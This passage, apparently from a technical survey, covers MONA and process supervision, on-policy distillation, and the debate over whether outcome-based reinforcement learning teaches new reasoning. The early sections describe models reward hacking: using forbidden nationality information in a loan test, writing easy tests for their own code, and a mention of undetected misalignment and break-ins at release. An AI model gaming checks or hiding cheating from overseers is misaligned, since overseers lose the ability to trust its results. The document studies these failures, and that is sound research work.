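A variation on the loan test shows the difference between the two meanings of process supervision most clearly. The researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score for the first step, much as in Monte Carlo labelling. They still trained the model one step at a time, but its decisions again came to depend on nationality. Training one step at a time is therefore not enough to prevent this behaviour if the score for each step comes from the final result.

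Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive test in which two agents in a series of auctions could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one at a tiny price. The agents explored such deals but never settled on one, even under ordinary reinforcement learning, so MONA had no cheating to prevent. The successful tests with language models lasted only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make cheating easy to find and observe. These tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

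### The cost in performance

MONA's real drawback is that it can steer a model away from good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time and later proved brilliant. An overseer who took it for a blunder would have withheld approval. Measured reward is a poor guide to this drawback. In the loan test, the model lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy, but it could have earned them only by using information it was supposed to ignore. In the coding test, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

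Approval also has to be informative enough to teach the task, because an agent that avoids cheating but seldom does the task is of little use. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the grid world with learned approval. The best calibrated version never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were pilot runs on a reduced budget, so better training may close much of the gap.

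Byrnes expects the loss of capability to become enormous at the level needed to transform the economy, and calls it "potentially infinite" because an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He accepts that Karnofsky's version prevents the narrow accident it addresses, but objects that the AI's only goal is for its next proposal to look good to an auditor, whether or not the project succeeds.

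In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The question might be exactly right, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The auditor has to favour it over a thousand or a million similar questions that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is reasonable, because otherwise training gives the AI no reason to choose the useful one. In the worst case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

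Gathering information poses a related problem. Suppose the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI doesn't know the rule, and the auditor can't tell whether it does. Training would reward requests that look useful to the auditor, whether or not they fill a gap in the AI's knowledge.

The main reply is that judging a plan is easier than devising and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ask the overseer to predict how useful a step will be to the agent, even if the overseer couldn't follow it up alone. The agent can explain its plan, and a good explanation might supply the missing context in the aeroplane example. But training would also reward explanations for being persuasive, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that allowing explanations can make cheating within a step more likely.

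Overseers can also make some mistakes without making the agent useless. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one commenter imagines an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step, and the agent is somewhat inefficient but still useful. This argument is convincing for everyday tasks, where the overseer can see that something has gone wrong. It is weaker for the aeroplane example, because the overseer may never recognise which question was the useful one.

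The disagreement is therefore about how much an overseer can judge without having done the work. An overseer's judgment is most doubtful when the AI knows far more than the overseer, which is also when a misleading result would be hardest to detect. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some brilliant plans to avoid harmful ones that nobody would recognise as harmful. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to try better monitoring first. Anthropic failed to detect severe misalignment before release, which makes that advice less reassuring but doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the break-ins.

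Byrnes has a further concern that would remain even if approval were easier to provide. To produce good proposals, an AI has to plan, pursue subgoals and anticipate what auditors will think. It may acquire long-term goals along the way, behave well while those goals match what auditors want, and act on them when they no longer do. Farquhar and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that an agent won't choose a step that commits its future self to a harmful plan. Their method removes one incentive for such behaviour but doesn't determine the agent's goals.

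Byrnes's estimate need not contradict OpenAI's 2023 claim that process supervision improved performance in mathematics. OpenAI tested only the first kind of process supervision, and only for choosing among finished solutions, so nobody had to give up a strategy because an overseer failed to understand it. Mathematical steps are also unusually easy for people to judge, since a line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of what the solver plans to do next.

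OpenAI also saw a safety benefit in training a model to reason in ways that people endorse. Farquhar and colleagues object that ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for both steps and results favours reasoning that looks good and earns a high final score, which can include undetected cheating. This happened in both their coding and loan tests, despite feedback on the first step. Byrnes's position is compatible with OpenAI's result, since he thought in 2023 that approving steps might have no disadvantage, or even an advantage, for the systems of the time. He expected a disadvantage to grow as AI systems became better at working things out for themselves.

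## The case for grading a model's own attempts token by token

Imitation gives a model feedback on every token, but on text that someone else wrote. Outcome feedback grades the model's own text, but with a single score for the whole attempt. Supporters of on-policy distillation think developers can get both advantages by having a student model write the attempt and a teacher model grade every token of it. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess engine that marks each of a novice's own moves on a scale from blunder to brilliant. The method resembles step-level feedback with steps one token long, except that nobody has to label steps or train a reward model.

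### How the grading works

The student writes an attempt, and the training software records the probability the student gave to each token it chose. The teacher then reads the attempt and assigns its own probability to each of those tokens, given the same preceding text. The advantage of a token is the difference between the two logarithms:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

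Here π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student and sₜ is the prompt plus the text before the token. The advantages go into the usual policy gradient update. The expected advantage over tokens sampled from the student is the negative reverse KL divergence, so training moves the student towards the teacher in the contexts that arise in the student's own attempts.

Suppose the student has written "36 − 7 =" in the pens problem. It gives 29 a probability of 0.75, 28 a probability of 0.20 and 27 a probability of 0.05, while the teacher gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the student writes 28, the advantage is log 0.01 − log 0.20 = −3.00. If it writes 29, the advantage is log 0.98 − log 0.75 = +0.27. The correct multiplication earlier in the attempt gets credit even if the student then writes 28. If the student gave 36 a probability of 0.80 and the teacher gave it 0.98, the advantage for that token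 is +0.20, whereas outcome feedback would have penalised the whole failed attempt.

If the student goes on to write "So 28 pens are left", the 28 gets almost no penalty, because after "36 − 7 = 28" both models give it a probability close to 1. Thinking Machines gives a real example, a puzzle about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the puzzle as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

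Developers usually want to penalise the original mistake, but doing so means that a teacher's grades don't measure the quality of the result. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) describes the signal as local, because it depends on the prediction at each point and not on the attempt's outcome. Developers who also want the result to count can add a verifier. Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes hybrids that use outcome scores to weight or filter the teacher's grades.

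The usual method also ignores how a token affects later grades, an approach that *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls myopic. If the teacher favours a shortcut that only it could finish, the student still gets credit for starting it. Thinking Machines tried also giving tokens credit for later grades, but found no improvement.

Grading token by token saves computation. *Flash-OPD* (2026) points out that a token's grade never changes as the text continues, so developers can grade an attempt while the student is still writing it and stop early. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which is much faster than writing one because it can process all the tokens at once. Thinking Machines needed to change only one line to add this grading to software that already penalises drift from a reference copy, as GRPO does, because the teacher simply replaced the reference copy. However,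 the teacher must share the student's tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system.

Thinking Machines also calls reverse KL "unhackable", because the student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. That would address DeepSeek's complaint that policies learn to exploit step scorers. But the student also gets credit for copying the teacher's bad habits. If outcome feedback has taught a teacher to write easy tests for its own programs, the teacher will assign easy tests a high probability, and the student will score well by writing them too.

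### What it costs

The best-known comparison of training compute comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers first trained a small model to imitate larger ones, after which it scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 55.6% after imitation, 61.3% after reinforcement learning and 63.3% after on-policy distillation.

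Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own student, which had reached 60% on AIME by imitating traces for 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates, using 77,000 prompts with four attempts each. The company estimates that reaching 70% through further imitation would take about nine times as much computation if the teacher's traces already exist, and 30 times as much if the developer has to generate them, as it would for a new task. Both estimates rely on the company's projection of how the score would rise with more imitation.

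These figures leave out the computation needed to train the teacher, which can take far more than distillation does. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with outcome feedback and then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while the original training had taken 70. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation overall, partly because it also works with shorter attempts and smaller batches. The company thinks this is because reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which a student can then learn without repeating the search.

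The student can even learn from a single problem. Thinking Machines trained it on 5,120 attempts at one calculus question, and it came close to the teacher's AIME score. Models trained repeatedly on one problem with outcome feedback often memorise the answer. The teacher's grades contain much more information, because each attempt takes the student through thousands of slightly different situations.

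### Outcome feedback for the teacher, token grades for the student

If discovery and copying are separate jobs, developers can use a different signal for each. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when problems with checkable answers are scarce, developers should use them to train the strongest available model with sparse outcome feedback, because that model is the most likely to find better solutions. They should then train the small model with dense grades from the strong one.

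In a test of this, a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with outcome feedback scored 79.3% on MATH and 25.2% on AIME 2024. Applying GRPO directly to the same student gave 75.9% and 19.8%. Without the teacher's outcome-feedback training, the student's MATH score was 7.8 points lower, below the direct GRPO score. A short period of imitation before distillation contributed 1.7 points, and the on-policy stage contributed 3.3. The ranking held for a Llama model and for a Qwen model that wrote code.

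### Merging specialists

Large developers also use the method to combine several models into one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of industry practice, explains that a model trained with reinforcement learning on one subject after another tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. Many companies therefore train a separate specialist for each subject, starting from the same base model, and then use the specialists to grade a single student. The specialists are usually no larger than the student, but each is better at its own subject.

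*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process in detail for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. For each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, DeepSeek first trained a specialist to imitate good examples and then improved it with GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different penalties for length. More than ten of these models then taught one student, which minimised

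$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where π_Eᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. The mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics problems, and the coding specialist on programs. This stage completely replaced one in which DeepSeek had trained a single model on many kinds of reward together.

DeepSeek grades every token in the vocabulary at each position, not just the one the student chose. In the pens example, the grade for the chosen token is −3.00 in a fifth of attempts, −1.61 in a twentieth and +0.27 in the rest. The average is −0.48, but any single attempt gives a poor estimate of it. Comparing the full lists of probabilities gives the exact average every time. It also directly favours a replacement, in this case 29, whereas penalising a sampled token, as Zhang notes, doesn't specify one. A penalty on 28 makes both 29 and 27 more probable,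 according to how likely the student already found each number.

The teachers' probabilities are difficult to store. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, each teacher produces more than a billion of them for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead stores the much smaller output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed.

DeepSeek found that grading only the chosen tokens often made training unstable. But Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that grading only those tokens worked about as well as comparing up to 64 likely tokens at each position. Their student model had only 1.5 billion parameters and a single teacher, so comparing more tokens may matter more when a large model learns from many teachers.

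Other companies use related methods. According to Hugging Face, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialist models. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the Chinese model as the teacher, to recover skills that GLM-5 had lost during later rounds of reinforcement learning.

### A model as its own teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution, while the student's contains only the problem. *dOPSD* (2026) argues that explaining a known answer is easier than producing one. A model that can't solve a problem might still recognise a good step towards a solution it has been given. This would remove the need for a stronger model as the teacher, but not the need for solutions.

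*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this explanation. The researchers gave the teacher correct solutions and trained Qwen3 models to match it. The smallest model moved closer to its teacher, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to 9.4%, and its responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. A teacher given the solution has little need to explore, so it assigns a low probability to words like "wait". A student that learns to match these probabilities stops checking its work, even though it lacks the solution that made checking unnecessary for the teacher.

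A popular version of the method nevertheless raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 26.3% to 49.6%. This version puts a very low cap on how much each possible token can contribute to the loss. He and colleagues show that the cap in effect reverses the training. It stops the loss from raising the probability of the tokens the teacher favours, while the other tokens keep gaining probability at their expense. In the pens example, the effective target for 29 is 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, slightly below the student's original 0.75. The student therefore moved away from the teacher as its score improved, and its responses more than doubled in length.

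To test this account, the researchers trained students away from their teachers. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 67.1%, and its responses became nearly four times as long. Accuracy still reached 60.4% when the teacher's solution came from an unrelated problem, so the gain can't have depended on knowing how to solve the problem at hand. In one set of runs where the push away from the teacher was too strong, every response grew until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero.

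The experiments used models that can reason at length but had that mode switched off. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from restoring reasoning behavior the models had already learned, and the same method might do little for a model that had never learned it. Other studies report mixed results. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites experiments in which gains persisted after researchers replaced or removed the solution, and one in which the solution explained part of the improvement in some settings. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation with the most effective hints, combined with GRPO, outperformed GRPO alone.

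The type of hint given to the teacher probably matters. A solution to one problem doesn't help with the next, and *dOPSD* cites an analysis showing that a student trained with such hints learns only a weak average of what many differently informed teachers would do. A general hint is easier to learn from. Hugging Face reports that the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model by adding a description of the desired behaviour to the teacher's prompt. The student can learn to behave that way on every task, even without the description.

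### Hints when every attempt fails

Worked solutions can also help outcome feedback when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to learn from. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) reveal part of a reference solution, or rationale, for such problems. The model first tries each problem without help. If all its attempts fail, it sees the first part of the solution on the next pass through the training problems, and more after each further failure. Once it succeeds, the hints get shorter again.

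When a hint leads to a better answer than any unaided attempt, the model trains to imitate that answer with the hint removed from the prompt. The model wrote the answer, so it is already in the model's own style, and a verifier has checked the result. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a hint. Eight unaided attempts would include at least one success 8% of the time, while four unaided attempts and four with the hint would include one 77% of the time.

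In a simulation with artificial problems, GRPO learned the easy problems but scored 0.0% on the hard ones. The new method scored 99.5% on the hard ones, even though the reference solutions contained systematic errors. Directly imitating those flawed solutions scored 12.8%. Training with the full solution always visible scored about 1%, because the model learned to copy the answer from the prompt. Successful runs used about seven guided answers on average. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many of the artificial problems, which may not be true of real problems.

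The gains on real problems were smaller. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% on MATH before training, 44.0% after GRPO and 55.2% after training with hints. On AIME 2024, the scores were 2.9%, 4.3% and 5.1%, so hints helped little on the problems the model found hardest.

### When the teacher's grades mislead

Token-by-token grading works only if the teacher has learned something the student has not. Li and colleagues compared two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model with slightly higher scores, trained on the same data as the student, and training with it brought no improvement.

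Li and colleagues then used the improved small model as the student and the larger model as the teacher. The student lost almost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than it did. Distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is better than its own, so choosing a teacher by its benchmark scores can make the student worse.

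A teacher can also be a poor judge of text it would never have written. To measure this, the researchers collected student attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a long attempt may already be beyond repair. But training also worked best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to instability that began at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. The student's mistakes can thus lead to text that is unfamiliar to the teacher as well, even though on-policy training was meant to solve the problem of compounding error in long responses.

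Imitation helps prepare the student for distillation. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses, which made its text more like the teacher's, and later distillation led to higher accuracy than distillation alone. Alibaba and Thinking Machines also started with imitation, so their results support combining the two methods more than replacing one with the other.

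A student that matches its teacher perfectly can't surpass it, although variants of the method may avoid this limit. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion parameters surpassed an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a logic puzzle. Ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through the same task and never caught up with the teacher.

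### Is it better than well-tuned imitation?

The strongest evidence against on-policy distillation comes from *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers merged three specialists into one student, using four base models with up to 8 billion parameters and two sets of specialists. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three tasks in which a model acts over many turns. They tuned each training method separately and measured how much of the specialists' improvement the student recovered.

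With the 8-billion-parameter model, imitation recovered 98.2% of the improvement in the first setting and 99.0% in the second, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. These differences were well within the variation between runs, and neither method was consistently better across the four models. But on-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU hours as imitation in the first setting (383 compared with 26) and 23.1 times as many in the second (416 compared with 18), mostly to generate the student's attempts. These figures leave out the compute needed to generate the teachers' traces for imitation, which a developer has to generate only once.

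Xie and colleagues think earlier studies made imitation look worse than it is. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about five times higher for imitation than for on-policy distillation, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage. Imitation also benefited more from discarding the teacher's failed attempts. When they repeated four published comparisons with better-tuned imitation and the failed attempts removed, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank from between 5.5 and 34.3 points to between 0.1 and 2.8.

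This doesn't contradict Alibaba's result, which compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, but it is harder to reconcile with Thinking Machines' estimated savings over imitation. One difference is that Thinking Machines' student had already imitated 400,000 traces and was improving slowly, so on-policy distillation may be most valuable once imitation starts to level off. Another is that specialists trained from the student's own base model write much like the student, which makes them easy to imitate.

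However, when larger, 8-billion-parameter specialists taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student the three multi-turn tasks, imitation recovered 99.3% of the specialists' improvement and on-policy distillation only 73.3%, though imitation did more damage to the student's other skills. Companies also differ in which method they use. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as models trained with on-policy distillation, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the recent Step 3.5 Flash learned by imitating text from their specialists.

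Developers may be able to merge specialists without any further training. If the specialists started from the same base model, developers can take the changes training made to each one's parameters and add a weighted sum of them to the base. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor, plus some testing to choose the weights. This method recovered an average of 99.0% of the specialists' improvement for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 87.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and it worked less well when the specialists' skills overlapped.

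## Does outcome feedback teach abilities the base model lacks?

Training a strong model with outcome feedback and having smaller models copy it makes most sense if the strong model finds solutions worth copying. Researchers disagree about whether this training leads the strong model to new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce ones its base model already wrote occasionally. Higher average accuracy doesn't show which is true, because a model that goes from solving a problem in 2% of attempts to 60% is far more useful but could already solve the problem before training.

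### Success over many attempts

Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For p = 0.02, this is 2% with one attempt and 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 73% with 64. A single set of k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number, n, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

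$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of 4 attempts is correct, 3 of the 6 possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 73% to 50%, so the two models' curves cross on a graph of pass@k against k.

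### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in almost every comparison that models trained with outcome feedback solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more when given enough attempts. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other developers had trained this way. They used six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to AIME, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

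In the researchers' own training runs, the loss grew with more training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

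Yue and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback sharpens a model, concentrating probability on good responses the base model could already write, and that the base model therefore limits what this training can achieve. In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at both small and large k. Their study was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later research responds to it.

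### Are the crossings real?

A lucky guess counts as a success in pass@k. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one 64% of the time. Guessing probably flatters base models most, because their answers vary more. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, especially as it also appears in coding, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. But the AIME check covers very few problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues attribute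 the crossings to the choice of metric, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* they conclude that outcome feedback can extend what a model is able to solve. ("Verifiable rewards" are outcome feedback from an automatic check, and many papers shorten the whole phrase to RLVR.)

A more serious problem is that the curves can cross by chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so if one is too low, the next probably is too, and one model's curve can fall below the other's over a whole range of k. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counts a crossover as real only if the trained model has a statistically clear lead at some smaller k and a statistically clear deficit at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models at ordinary token limits, including four that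 Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one model met this standard, by a narrow margin, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests.

Token limits can also create or hide a crossing, because a response that is cut off counts as wrong. In one comparison on 1,000 problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's responses but only 12% of the trained model's, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the crossing wasn't statistically significant. At 32,000 it was.

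Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems absent from the tested model's training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Yang's controlled experiment provides the best support for Yue and colleagues. Yang trained several copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model by GRPO or by imitation, then gave each copy up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the imitation version stayed ahead throughout. Some small models therefore do lose coverage at large k, but outcome feedback doesn't always cause this loss.

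### What the training changes

If outcome feedback only sharpened a model, sharpening the base model another way should help about as much. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with GRPO. They used power sampling, which needs no training and samples whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a response twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. This recovered none of the gain on AIME and between 18% and 27% of it on the easier MATH-500 benchmark, depending on the model. The AIME result doesn't cleanly rule out sharpening, because power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

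The researchers then combined the two models within a single response. At each position, they compared the two models' most probable tokens. If these matched, they sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, they used the trained model's most probable token. They made this substitution at only about 4% of positions, but accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

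Part of the benefit came from the first word. The trained model tended to start with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model's choices at later points of disagreement contributed more. When the software used the base model's most probable token at those points instead, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A simple rule that imitated the trained model by inserting "Wait" after certain section headings cut accuracy to 4.5%, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

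These results don't fit a simple version of either position. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it evidently had most of the skills it needed. But it had ranked each borrowed token below another choice, and strengthening its existing preferences did not produce those tokens. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which replacements mattered.

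Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model also preserved more variety than training did. At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The trained model's token choices are evidently more useful than one would judge from its own pass@256. However, the mixture has to run both models at every token, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its results don't prove that training created solutions the base model could never write.

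Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked in 20 released models with up to 32 billion parameters for solutions that the base model lacks. Yang distinguished these gains, called "reach", from accuracy gained by finishing within the token limit or by being right more often after finishing. A problem counts towards reach if the trained model solves it and the base model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, Yang subtracted the same quantity with the two models' roles reversed. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

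Most of the apparent new abilities could be explained in other ways. Yang examined 121 cases from four base models in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer qualified when Yang generated new responses, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3. All 20 models were trained from models that could already reason at length, so outcome feedback may have had less to add than it would to a model fresh from pretraining. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, finding that training changed the probabilities of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

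### Which solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. These "boundary" problems are ones it solves in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), which means a success rate above about 0.2%. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points.

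Zhou attributes this to the model losing the rare correct approach before training can reinforce it. If successes are rare, most groups of attempts contain none and provide no training signal for GRPO. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters. Once the correct approach becomes too improbable, the model stops sampling it. Zhou therefore kept the model close to its base on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts had failed, and used GRPO on the rest. Averaged over three runs, this raised pass@256 from 68.3% with ordinary GRPO to 73.0%, and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%.

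Zhou's scores for the base model and for one of the GRPO runs match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they aren't an independent replication. Zhou's paper also gives inconsistent counts of the problems lost, with 201 in total but 654 among boundary problems alone.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Chen Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that a base model had solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Among problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the typical one that remained solvable became two to seven times as likely to be solved. The loss at large k came entirely from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems that the trained model never solved.

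On those problems, the trained model had settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Over 99% of its responses finished normally, so it wasn't running out of tokens. Even when Yang started its responses with as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, it still got most of the problems wrong.

A few such failures can outweigh many improvements. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 2.5%. If the one-attempt chance instead rises from 1% to 50%, pass@256 on that problem rises by only 8 points, from 92% to nearly 100%.

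### Evidence of new solutions

Because of this asymmetry, pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

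Suqin Yuan and colleagues argue that training on problems the model can already solve holds back pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve pass@256 but still makes the model's responses less varied. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under GRPO, so they gave each failed attempt a negative reward, which makes the model less likely to repeat approaches that don't work.

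A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks it gained at most 0.4 points over the base model, while ordinary GRPO and a simpler algorithm both scored below the base model. These results are stronger evidence that training can preserve the base model's solutions than that it can add many new ones. Also, a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so some problems that seem newly solvable may only have needed more attempts.

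Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains from choosing problems by difficulty. In each of three rounds, they had the current model attempt every training problem 256 times to measure the problem's difficulty. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems, half just within its reach and half just beyond it, and then used GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary outcome feedback lowered it by 0.5 points.

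The models also learn from the teacher's solutions, so this is not a test of outcome feedback alone. They get only twenty examples a round, but these target exactly the problems from which GRPO can't learn. Some of the baselines also look too low. One of the five models is the 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, for which DeepSeek reported 86% on AIME 2024, but in the tests by Cai and colleagues it scored 0.0% with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Something in the set-up, perhaps a token limit or the answer format, must have lowered its score, and part of the reported gain may come from learning to work within that set-up.

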